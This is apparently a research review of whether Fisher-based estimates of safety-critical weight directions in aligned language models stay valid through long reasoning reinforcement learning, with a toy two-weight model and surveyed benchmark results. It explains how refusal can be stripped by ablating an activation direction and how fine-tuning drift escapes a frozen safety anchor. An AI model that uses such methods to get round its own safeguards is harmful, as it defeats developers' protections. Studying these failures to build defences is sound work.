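# Whether safety-critical parameter directions stay stable under long reasoning reinforcement learning

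## What a safety-critical direction is and how its estimate can go out of date

A large language model first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then, in safety training, to refuse requests for harmful help. The result is the *aligned model*. Developers often train it further with reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL), also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning on a mathematics or programming problem, and an automatic checker rewards it when the final answer is correct. The reward does not depend on whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and this training can run for thousands of steps after the last safety example.

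Training on even a small amount of harmless data can weaken refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Its unsafe rate (the share of harmful requests on which a judge finds that the model gave harmful help) was 0% on a standard test set. After they trained it on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples, the rate rose to 59.6%. This was supervised training on example answers, not RL.

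One family of defences tries to prevent such losses by estimating which weights, or combinations of weights, refusal depends on, and then penalising later movement along them. The estimate is made only once, on the aligned model, and whether it still describes the model after thousands of steps of reasoning RL is an open question. Without a clear idea of what the estimate is, it is easy to answer the wrong version of that question.

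### Reasoning RL and the anchor on outputs

Much reasoning RL uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of answers, 64 in that paper, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm turns rewards into "advantages" by comparing each answer with its own group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in the others. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing any one token's probability. In *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, the reward is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. If 16 of 64 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

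GRPO's objective can also contain a penalty, −β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient β to 0.04. If the reference is fixed at the aligned model, the penalty discourages the trained model's outputs from drifting away from the aligned model's, and one might hope that it also preserves refusal.

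In practice there is little basis for that hope. DAPO omits the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the other systems without the penalty, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that keep it. Skywork-OR1's developers tried training with the penalty and found that it held the model so close to the reference model that scores on a mathematics competition levelled off.

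Training runs that keep the KL penalty often change its reference model. During the training of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL term comes to dominate the loss over a long run and the updates shrink, and resetting the reference to a recent snapshot lets learning continue. After the first reset, however, the penalty no longer measures divergence from the aligned model.

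Even with a fixed reference, the KL term would not measure changes in how the model answers harmful requests, because GRPO computes the divergence on answers to the training questions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, point out that alignment depends on divergence on the alignment prompts, which may look nothing like the fine-tuning data. A model can keep solving equations the same way while changing how it answers a request for malware. A developer could add harmful prompts to the KL term, but would then have to keep those prompts and a copy of the aligned model in the training loop.

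A *parameter-space anchor* avoids that problem. It limits how far the weights move from the aligned model's weights, θ*, and needs only θ* and a record of which movements matter for safety.

### The Fisher matrix

Let θ be the vector of all the model's weights, and let D_safe be a set of harmful prompts x. Guo and colleagues define the safety loss as the average divergence, on those prompts, between the aligned model's answers and the current model's:

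L_safe(θ) = E over x in D_safe of D_KL( π_θ*(·|x) ‖ π_θ(·|x) )

To see how this loss grows, take a small change Δθ and expand the log-probability of an answer y to second order. With s for the gradient of log π(y|x) at θ* and H for its matrix of second derivatives:

log π_θ*+Δθ(y|x) ≈ log π_θ*(y|x) + sᵀΔθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

Now average over answers that the aligned model itself would give. Probabilities sum to one whatever the weights, so the average of s is zero and the linear term vanishes. Differentiating the same constraint a second time shows that the average of H is minus the average of ssᵀ. The divergence is the average drop in log-probability, so what remains is

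L_safe(θ* + Δθ) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F(θ*) Δθ, with F(θ*) = E[s sᵀ]

F is the Fisher information matrix. The approximation's error grows with the cube of the size of Δθ, so it is negligible for a tiny step but can be any size for a large one.

The eigenvectors of F are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the sensitivity along its direction. A step of length α along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has an effect of about ½λα². The *safety-critical directions* are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the *safety subspace* is the space they span. How many eigenvectors to include is a choice. *SafeAnchor* (2026), a method for protecting safety through successive rounds of fine-tuning, keeps enough to account for 90% of the sum of all eigenvalues. A summary that takes less computation keeps only the diagonal of F, which has one entry F_i per weight, and treats F_i as that weight's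 importance.

This loss does not distinguish changes that weaken safety from changes that strengthen it. A model that refuses harmful requests more firmly than before has also diverged from the aligned model, so Fisher importance measures how easily safety behaviour changes, whether for better or worse.

The full matrix for a model with 8 billion weights would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every published measurement is an approximation. Guo and colleagues compute a separate matrix for each module of each layer from 100 safety examples. In the unaligned starting model, the leading direction accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for safety, compared with 27% for science questions. Some of that concentration is an artefact, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The comparison with science questions is better evidence that refusal depends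 on unusually few directions, because it used the same number of examples.

A Fisher estimate also depends on which answers are averaged over. The derivation requires answers drawn from the model. Many implementations instead use the recorded correct answer from a dataset, which gives the "empirical Fisher", and Guo and colleagues do this with refusals as the target. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared the variants on a sequence of image-classification tasks. Final accuracy was 84.9% with protection based on the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, and 69.5% with no protection. On an easier benchmark the best accuracies hardly differed, but a popular shortcut that squares the gradients of whole batches needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger. Two Fisher estimates can therefore differ on the same model, so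 comparing estimates from before and after training means little unless both were computed the same way.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The standard way to turn importances into an anchor comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

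L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and it pulls harder on weights with higher importance. The number λ, which is unrelated to the eigenvalues above, sets the penalty's overall strength. In a test on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different order for each task, penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved performance on the old task fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the new one. Scaling the penalty by the Fisher diagonal preserved performance on the old task while leaving enough freedom to learn the new one.

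The formula comes from a Bayesian argument. EWC approximates the probability distribution over the weights θ, given the old data, with a Gaussian centred on θ* whose precision is the diagonal of F. This is accurate only if θ* is close to a minimum of the old loss and the loss stays roughly quadratic over the whole distance the weights move. The effects of different weights must also not interact, because the diagonal leaves out every interaction. The method is useful only if there is a good solution to the new task near θ*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues think is likely in large networks, where many settings of the weights perform equally well.

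Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested their importance estimate by training an agent on a single Atari game and then adding random noise to its weights. As expected, noise that was smaller on weights estimated to be more important did less damage than uniform noise. Noise confined to directions with *zero* estimated importance should have done no damage, but it did as much as the noise scaled by importance. The estimate was overconfident that some directions were unimportant, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought was probably the method's chief limitation.

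That result matters for long reasoning RL because training under the penalty will move along the directions that a frozen estimate leaves unconstrained. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) attributes this weakness to the Fisher matrix being estimated at a single point in parameter space, so it contains no information about the loss farther away.

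Several groups have applied the idea to safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) uses EWC with safety alignment as the old task and downstream fine-tuning as the new one. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) splits each weight update into a part inside the leading Fisher directions and a remainder, and penalises the first part by its Fisher-weighted size. In a two-weight example, the importances are 9 and 1, so a step along the sensitive axis is penalised nine times as heavily as an equal step along the other. Das, Borah and colleagues report up to 50% less alignment drift than with ordinary fine-tuning. Oddly, they define their Fisher matrix through the gradients of the *task* loss. The link to safety comes from a separate check, in which updates along the leading eigenvectors lowered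 the model's accuracy at refusing unsafe prompts.

### Directions in weight space and directions in activation space

A good deal of research on refusal concerns a different object that also goes by the name of a direction. While a model processes a prompt, each layer adds its output to a running vector of activations, the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these vectors over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

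r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

The *refusal direction* r is the candidate that worked best on held-out prompts, out of one computed for each layer and each token position after the instruction. Deleting the component along r from every activation (x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx, with r̂ the unit vector along r) made 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, comply with harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

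The refusal direction is a pattern in the model's activations on a given prompt, and it has as many components as the residual stream is wide, typically a few thousand. A safety-critical direction in the Fisher sense is a way of changing the model's weights, and it has one component per weight, so billions. Arditi and colleagues show that removing the refusal direction r from the activations is equivalent to editing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW. One activation direction thus corresponds to a particular, fairly large edit spread over the whole network. There is no reason for that edit to coincide with the leading Fisher eigenvector, which is the direction along which a change of a given size has the largest effect. Springer and colleagues prove a looser link: if the safety gradients of a layer concentrate in a few activation dimensions, then the Fisher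 matrix is also low-rank.

So finding that the refusal direction has not moved does not show that a weight anchor is still valid. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the sensitivity of the weights had changed a great deal after the 100 benign examples, yet the activations on harmful prompts still carried a refusal signal. That signal grew through the later layers, but a competing signal for compliance had grown larger.

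### An example with two weights

The smallest model in which an estimate can go out of date has two weights, a and b, one harmful prompt, and two possible answers, refuse or comply. The refusal logit is z = a·b, so the model refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). We can think of b as how strongly an early layer detects harm, and a as how strongly a late layer turns that detection into a refusal.

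The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p when the answer is a refusal and −p when it is compliance. Squaring and averaging gives p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p). Since z changes by b per unit of a, and by a per unit of b, the diagonal Fisher entries are

F_a = p(1−p)·b² and F_b = p(1−p)·a²

The aligned model has a = 3 and b = 1. Reasoning training then adapts the late layer to other purposes, which lowers a to 0.5 and leaves b unchanged.

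| | Aligned model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (a, b) | (3, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Refusal probability | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Fisher entry for a | 0.045 | 0.235 |
| Fisher entry for b | 0.41 | 0.059 |
| Safety loss by the frozen estimate | 0 | 0.14 nats |
| True safety loss | 0 | 0.31 nats |

The frozen estimate of the KL divergence is ½ × 0.045 × 2.5² ≈ 0.14 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The true divergence is 0.953·ln(0.953/0.622) + 0.047·ln(0.047/0.378) ≈ 0.31 nats, more than twice as much. The ranking has also reversed. At the start b was nine times as important as a, but at the end a is four times as important as b.

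The underestimate comes from a separate mechanism, the factor p(1−p), which is small when the model is nearly certain and rose about fivefold as refusal became less certain. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, describe the same effect in image classifiers. When the trained network is confidently correct, its gradients almost vanish, so EWC assigns low importance to the weights that produce the correct answer. A well-aligned model refuses blatant requests with near certainty, so we should expect its safety importances to be too low even when they are first estimated.

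The ranking reverses for a different reason. Because a and b are multiplied together, how much b matters depends on the value of a, which has changed. The leading eigenvector of the full Fisher matrix points along (b, a), so it rotates by 45 degrees, from (1, 3) to (1, 0.5). Only 10% of the training update's squared length lies along the old leading direction, while 80% lies along the new one.

The measurements by Guo and colleagues look like a large-scale version of the first mechanism, with perhaps some of the second. Safety training lowered the largest safety eigenvalue by roughly two orders of magnitude across most layers. After the 100 benign examples, that eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in one module of the last layer, while the corresponding figure for science questions was about 1.2. The 11.2 calls for some caution because the empirical Fisher with refusals as targets contains (1−p)² in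 place of p(1−p), so it reacts even more strongly to falling confidence. In the two-weight example, its entry for a would grow about 63-fold. A drop in refusal alone would therefore raise the measured sensitivity. But that would tend to raise the eigenvalues in all layers together, and those in the middle layers kept falling, so the distribution of sensitivity across the network probably did shift. Guo and colleagues compared the sizes of the leading eigenvalues before and after, but not the eigenvectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the directions rotated.

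### Three tests of a frozen estimate

The most literal test is a geometric one: recomputing the Fisher matrix on a later checkpoint, with the same recipe, and comparing the rankings of the weights or the angle between the old and new subspaces. The two-weight model fails this test outright. In a real model, the comparison needs a baseline, because two estimates from different samples of prompts on the *same* checkpoint will also differ somewhat.

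A functional test checks whether intervening on the old direction still changes refusal. In the aligned two-weight model, lowering b by 0.5 cuts the refusal probability by 0.13. After training, the same intervention cuts it by 0.06. The old critical weight still affects refusal, though less, so an estimate can pass a functional test even after failing a geometric one. Similarly, in activation space, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports clearly different geometric directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A change in a direction's angle is therefore weak evidence that its effect has changed.

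For someone who wants to keep a model safe, the most important test is whether training with the constraint in place keeps the unsafe rate low. This test is also the easiest to misread, because almost any restraint on training preserves some safety. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes the original weights and trains only a small added component, using no information about safety. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on the most heavily safety-trained Llama model, LoRA held the unsafe rate to 11% after 100 examples, compared with 59.6% under ordinary fine-tuning, and to 31.2% after 5,000 examples, compared with 67.6%. An anchor built on safety-critical directions therefore has to preserve more safety than an equally strong restraint on arbitrary directions, at equal progress on the new task. Otherwise, the result is mainly evidence that training less preserves safety.

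Passing one test does not imply passing the others. A strong enough anchor can preserve refusal even if the ranking it is based on is out of date, because the weights hardly move. The old direction may also still control refusal when someone intervenes on it, even while training weakens refusal through changes that the constraint does not restrict.

### Movement into the subspace and change of the subspace

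Refusal can fail in two ways when the estimate of the safety-critical directions is frozen. In *movement into the subspace*, the weights move along directions that were safety-critical from the start and that the estimate correctly identified. In *change of the subspace*, different directions become safety-critical during training, and the weights move along those.

A constant penalty can limit movement into the subspace because it grows with the square of the displacement along the old directions. If such movement still erodes refusal, a larger λ is a sensible response. However, the penalty's coefficients and centre are fixed, so it does not adjust when the subspace itself changes.

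The two-weight model shows this most clearly under a hard constraint that forbids all movement along the old leading direction (1, 3). Training can then move only at right angles to it, along (3, −1). Under the frozen Fisher matrix, the estimated loss from any such movement is exactly zero. Yet moving by 0.9 times (3, −1) leads to a = 5.7 and b = 0.1, where z is 0.57. Refusal has fallen from 0.95 to 0.64 and the true loss is 0.28 nats, even though the weights never moved into the frozen subspace. The sensitive direction turned by about 17 degrees along the way, so movement that was harmless at the start became harmful.

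EWC's cruder diagonal penalty does better here. It ignores that the effects of raising a and lowering b cancel at first, so it assigns the same path a penalty of 0.33 nats (for λ = 1), slightly more than the true loss. This is mostly luck, since the same penalty gave less than half the true loss for lowering a. Still, a constant penalty can help indirectly against change of the subspace, by keeping the weights so close to θ* that the subspace has little chance to change. Raising λ strengthens this effect, but it also further restricts weights that no longer matter and that the new task could have used.

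Researchers disagree about how close the weights must stay to the aligned model for the estimate to hold. Springer and colleagues argue that a fixed safety subspace is a valid assumption only in a vanishingly small neighbourhood of the aligned model. They also argue that the curvature of the training loss steers the weights into the sensitive directions even when training starts in a harmless direction. One remedy is to re-estimate the sensitive directions during training, as SafeAnchor does after each round of fine-tuning. But if the anchor is updated too, the penalty preserves the current model's behaviour rather than the aligned model's. In the two-weight model, recomputing both at a = 0.5 gives importances that are accurate for the current model, but the penalty then preserves a refusal probability of 0.62.

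## Whether reasoning training makes models less safe

Anchoring safety-critical directions is useful only if reasoning RL would otherwise weaken refusal. Many reports find that reasoning models are less safe than ordinary chat models, but few compare a model with its own earlier version, and fewer still separate the effect of RL from that of the other training that goes into a reasoning model. The comparisons that come closest to doing so suggest that supervised training on reasoning traces reduces safety a lot, while short runs of reasoning RL reduce it only a little.

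### Early reports on DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

The worry dates from early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 along with several smaller models distilled from it, which were trained to imitate R1's written-out solutions. Several groups soon reported that these models refused harmful requests less reliably than chat models did. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports a typical comparison using AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions on which an automatic scorer rates answers from 0 (harmful) to 1 (safe). On questions about deception, the distilled model with 7 billion weights scored 0.35 and the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91. The gap was about as wide for harmful information, and the distilled model scored even lower when the scorer rated its reasoning along with its answer.

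*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between smaller models. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, the unsafe rate was 58.2% for the distilled model with 1.5 billion weights and 5.7% for the chat model of the same size.

These gaps are large, but the distilled models were not trained from the chat models they are compared with. DeepSeek built its 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that had never gone through the chat model's safety training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on 1,000 harmful requests, the mathematics model gave harmful answers to 62.6% and the chat model to 14.3%. Much of the gap may therefore have existed before the reasoning training began.

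### Separating supervised tuning, RL and distillation

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to separate the effects of different kinds of training. It audits released reasoning models in three groups, comparing each model with an instruction-tuned model of the same size. The supervised group contains the s1.1 models, which learned from example reasoning traces. The distilled group contains four DeepSeek models, and the RL group contains DeepScaleR, with 1.5 billion weights, and a few larger models. Besides refusal, the audit covers toxic text, stereotyping, moral judgement, privacy, and questions about events after the models' training data ends.

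When the models continued offensive text under neutral instructions, the average toxicity score was 17.7 for the instruction-tuned models, 41.9 for the supervised group, 31.4 for the RL group and 20.3 for the distilled group. Under a general jailbreak, the stereotyping rate was 1.8% for the instruction-tuned models, 6.9% for the supervised group, 11.2% for the RL group and 8.8% for the distilled group. Kini and colleagues conclude that supervised tuning changes behaviour the most overall and that RL has the worst effect on stereotyping.

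The conclusion about supervised tuning looks solid. The s1.1 models really do start from the instruction-tuned models, and toxicity rose at all three sizes. (Some of their other failures may have more to do with formatting. The smallest one counted as refusing every harmless moral question when it saw no examples, and none of them when it saw five.)

The conclusion about RL is much weaker, because DeepScaleR's developers applied RL to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, not to the instruction-tuned model in the comparison. The audit also tested the distilled model, which is the right baseline for measuring the effect of RL. Toxicity was 11.9 for the instruction-tuned model, 23.3 for the distilled model and 23.6 for DeepScaleR. Stereotyping on neutral prompts was 16%, 39% and 43%, respectively. Nearly all of the increase in toxicity and most of the increase in stereotyping came before RL started.

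Kini and colleagues tested DeepCoder-1.5B, which was trained on programming problems, and found almost the same toxicity as in DeepScaleR. They take this as evidence that GRPO itself raises toxicity, regardless of the subject matter. But both models were trained from the same distilled model, which is a simpler explanation for the match. The RL group's average for stereotyping on neutral prompts, 14.4%, comes almost entirely from DeepScaleR, since the other two models in that average scored 0% and 0.2%.

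The two 4B models in the RL group produced much more toxic text than the instruction-tuned model they were compared with. But the models are separate releases within the Qwen3 family, so the comparison does not show which stage of training caused the difference.

The audit has no measurement of how RL affects refusal, the behaviour that matters most here. Kini and colleagues report that the safety score fell from 80% to 20% on HADES, a set of harmful requests, but they ran that test only on distilled models.

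### A theorem that reasoning RL preserves safety

Cho and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, argue that reasoning RL should leave safety intact. In their account, the model first samples a path r, a general pattern of reasoning, and then samples tokens along that path. Each path has a fixed probability g(r) of leading to a correct answer and a fixed probability s(r) of leading to a safe one.

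Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

p*(r) = p_ref(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. RL thus reweights the paths that the reference model already had, in favour of those that succeed more often. It cannot introduce a path to which the reference model gave zero probability.

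Now let w(r) = exp(g(r)/β). The average safety after training is E[s·w] / E[w], with both averages taken over the reference model's paths. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

If success and safety are statistically independent across paths, their covariance is zero and safety does not change, however much reasoning improves. Cho and colleagues expect this independence to hold for a well-designed reward, such as one that is zero outside the target task. When it does not hold, they bound the change in safety by the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

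Independence can fail badly. For example, a chemistry question might have a checkable but dangerous answer, and the reference model might refuse it 90% of the time and otherwise answer correctly. A refusal earns no reward. With β = 0.1, the weight on the answering paths is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the optimal policy refuses only 0.04% of the time. The χ² bound is uninformative here because it comes to about 3, and a probability can't change by more than 1.

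Mathematics datasets contain few questions like that, but the theorem still does not cover ordinary reasoning RL's effect on harmful requests. The reward and the KL penalty cover only the training questions, so the formula for p* does not apply to a request for malware unless someone adds that request to the training set.

Training a real network to solve equations also changes its answers to harmful requests, because the same weights produce both. The theorem doesn't model weights, so it can't rule out this side effect, which a parameter-space anchor is supposed to limit. At most, it shows that rewarding correct mathematics gives the model no direct incentive to become less safe.

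### Measurements before and after reasoning RL

The experiments by Cho and colleagues are more useful than the theorem, because they compare each model with the actual model it was trained from. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models, including both published RL models and ones they trained themselves. They drew harmful requests from five sets: 1,000 varied requests (I-BeaverTails), 178 about hate speech (I-CoNa), 100 about physical safety (I-PhysicalSafety), 100 general harmful questions (Q-Harm) and 40 on controversial topics (I-Controversial). One automatic judge classified each answer as harmful or not, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

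Across all models and sets, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). After supervised training on reasoning traces it rose by 24.8 points. The results on I-BeaverTails, by far the largest set, show where the two averages come from:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
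| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

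The overall fall in the rate of harmful answers after RL comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most requests even before RL. The rate rose in every other RL row. The Instruct rows matter most for this report's question because only those models had gone through safety training that RL could erode. The rise for the 32B model is nearly four standard errors, and the second judge's average score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. The other two rises in the Instruct rows could be noise. The Instruct models trained on mathematics showed no consistent change on the four smaller sets.

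The claim in the paper's subtitle, "maintains safety guardrails", is therefore a little too strong for the aligned models. Still, the 6-point rise is far smaller than the 18 and 40 points that supervised training added to the same 32B model.

However, supervised training improved that model's math performance much more than RL did. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 16.7% after RL, a gain of one problem. The two supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. RL may have preserved more safety only because it changed the model less. To show that RL itself preserves safety better, Cho and colleagues would need an RL model that had improved as much as the supervised ones.

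The paper's own runs are also a poor guide to long training. They used GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems (the paper's table of settings lists the harder MATH dataset instead), and stopped early, at an unreported number of steps. The KL coefficient was tiny, at 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. At 0.0001, the theorem's optimal policy would favour one path over another by a factor of 22,000 if its success rate were just 0.001 higher. A run that stops early is far from that policy, so a stable unsafe rate does little to confirm the theorem.

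*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence in the other direction. It reports that safety fell steadily over 200 steps as models learned from coding tasks they had set themselves.

### OLMo 3 from stage to stage

The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints of its open OLMo 3 models after each major training stage, which offers another way to check whether reasoning training makes models less safe. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version reasons first. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RL.

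Latif and colleagues tested the 7B checkpoints on SORRY-Bench and on AILuminate, a set of 1,200 harmful prompts. A Claude model judged the final answers separately from the reasoning. The pretrained model, before any of these stages, had unsafe rates of 39.0% on SORRY-Bench and 35.4% on AILuminate. The later checkpoints were all much safer:

| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, AILuminate |
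|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| DPO | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| RL | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

The unsafe rate rose during preference tuning in both versions and on both benchmarks. In the Think version, the RL stage then reversed most or all of that rise. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which classifies many more answers as harmful, shows the same pattern for Think, with unsafe rates of 34.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.3% after DPO and 34.6% after RL. If RL had been weakening refusal, we would expect the unsafe rate to rise during that stage.

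The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence of a change in safety. Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct model from the supervised stage twice on SORRY-Bench with the same settings and got 3.0% and 3.9%. That 0.9-point gap is as large as the difference between the supervised and RL stages of Instruct on that benchmark. The rise from 4.8% to 9.8% on AILuminate is too large to dismiss as variation between runs, but most of it came with DPO.

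After RL, the Think model's unsafe rate is 3.7 points higher than the Instruct model's on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 points higher on AILuminate. Both differences are statistically significant, but Latif and colleagues caution that the two versions had different training data and objectives. The gap may therefore not be due to reasoning training.

The order of training is a further obstacle. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers started supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct model from the Think model's supervised checkpoint, because this warm start improved performance. The Instruct model had therefore already gone through supervised reasoning training. The developers then trained it on new data without reasoning traces, and the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.9% to 3.0%. The new examples may have taught it to refuse more often, or a model may refuse more readily when it answers directly.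 Comparing the checkpoints can't separate these explanations.

The same developers also released "RL-Zero" models, made by applying RL directly to the pretrained model. The unsafe rate of these models varied widely with the reward. On SORRY-Bench it was 39.0% before RL, and 35.1% after RL on mathematics, 25.7% on code, 10.3% on following instructions, 20.2% on a mixture and 55.7% on general tasks. After RL on mathematics, the rate fell on SORRY-Bench but rose on AILuminate, from 35.4% to 39.2%.

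These models had no safety training, so their results can't show whether RL erodes it. The results do suggest that a mathematics reward by itself does little to make harmful answers more or less likely, which fits the modest reading of Cho and colleagues' theorem. A model that has learned mainly to satisfy formatting instructions may also have a low unsafe rate because it does the harmful task badly, rather than because it refuses.

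### Thinking on and off with the same weights

All of these comparisons are between models with different weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a cleaner experiment, because users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen3 in both modes on the same prompts. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the model with 0.6 billion weights, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The rise in the largest model was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

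The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. The 8B model complied with 37.1% of harmful requests without thinking and 58.6% with thinking, as scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge. The increases are also larger, at 5 to 13 points, and significant at every model size when a response is counted as unsafe if either its reasoning or its answer contains harmful help.

Other groups mostly agree that thinking makes models less safe. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that thinking raised the share of harmful answers to 2,000 jailbreak prompts in every Qwen3 model tested. Jia and colleagues saw Qwen3-8B's safety score for deception drop from 0.90 to 0.71. By contrast, *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that thinking increased risk in the smallest and largest Qwen3 models but made the mid-sized ones safer, with more refusals and less usable harmful detail. The studies all used different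 benchmarks and judges, so it is hard to tell whether thinking makes the mid-sized models safer.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that turning thinking on didn't change whether the model refused or complied for between 70% and 97% of prompts. Where the outcome did change, three of the four models, including Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3's Think model, tended to comply too often, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse too often. No model got consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

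Safety can fall in these experiments even though the weights are identical in both modes, so the difference can't come from weights moving into the safety subspace or from the subspace itself changing. The model has written several hundred or several thousand extra tokens before answering, and its answer depends on them.

This matters for how we read reports of degradation. Suppose a developer tests an aligned model that answers directly, trains it with reasoning RL, and then tests the new model, which thinks first. The change in the unsafe rate has two parts:

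total change = (aligned model thinking − aligned model answering directly) + (trained model thinking − aligned model thinking)

Only the second part comes from the training's effect on the weights, but the first can be large enough to matter. The gaps of 3.7 and 5.6 points between OLMo's final Think and Instruct models are within the range of 1.7 to 9.1 points that Latif and colleagues found when they turned Qwen3's thinking mode on or off. Cho and colleagues avoided much of this problem by asking every model, before and after training, to think step by step, which is one reason to give their small increases more weight than the large gaps between distilled models and chat models.

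The mode also affects the estimate of safety-critical directions. If a developer computes the Fisher matrix from short refusals without reasoning, it measures the sensitivity of direct answers. Kini and colleagues point out that the divergence between two reasoning models splits into a part for the reasoning and a part for the answer given that reasoning. Training could therefore change what the model ends up doing by changing its reasoning, even if it leaves the answering step alone. An estimate from direct refusals might miss the weights responsible, even before any drift.

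A steady unsafe rate also doesn't show that the directions stayed the same. In the earlier two-weight model, the refusal probability depends only on the product a·b. If training moves the weights (a, b) from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the model still refuses 95% of the time, but the importance of a rises from 0.045 to 0.41 and that of b falls from 0.41 to 0.045. A behavioural test would miss this change, and a frozen anchor would still protect b more strongly than a, even though a is now more important.

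## The argument that curvature bends training into safety-critical directions

Behavioural tests can miss such changes, so it helps to know what theory predicts about the weights. Springer and colleagues at Princeton University make the most developed argument that a frozen estimate of the safety subspace will fail. They accept that training on an unrelated task may start at right angles to this subspace. But they argue that the curvature of the training loss then bends the path into it, and that the damage grows with the fourth power of training time.

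Their mathematics supports the narrower conclusion that unconstrained training can drift into directions that were safety-critical from the start, which is a reason to use an anchor. It does not show that the safety-critical directions themselves change, which would make an anchor outdated.

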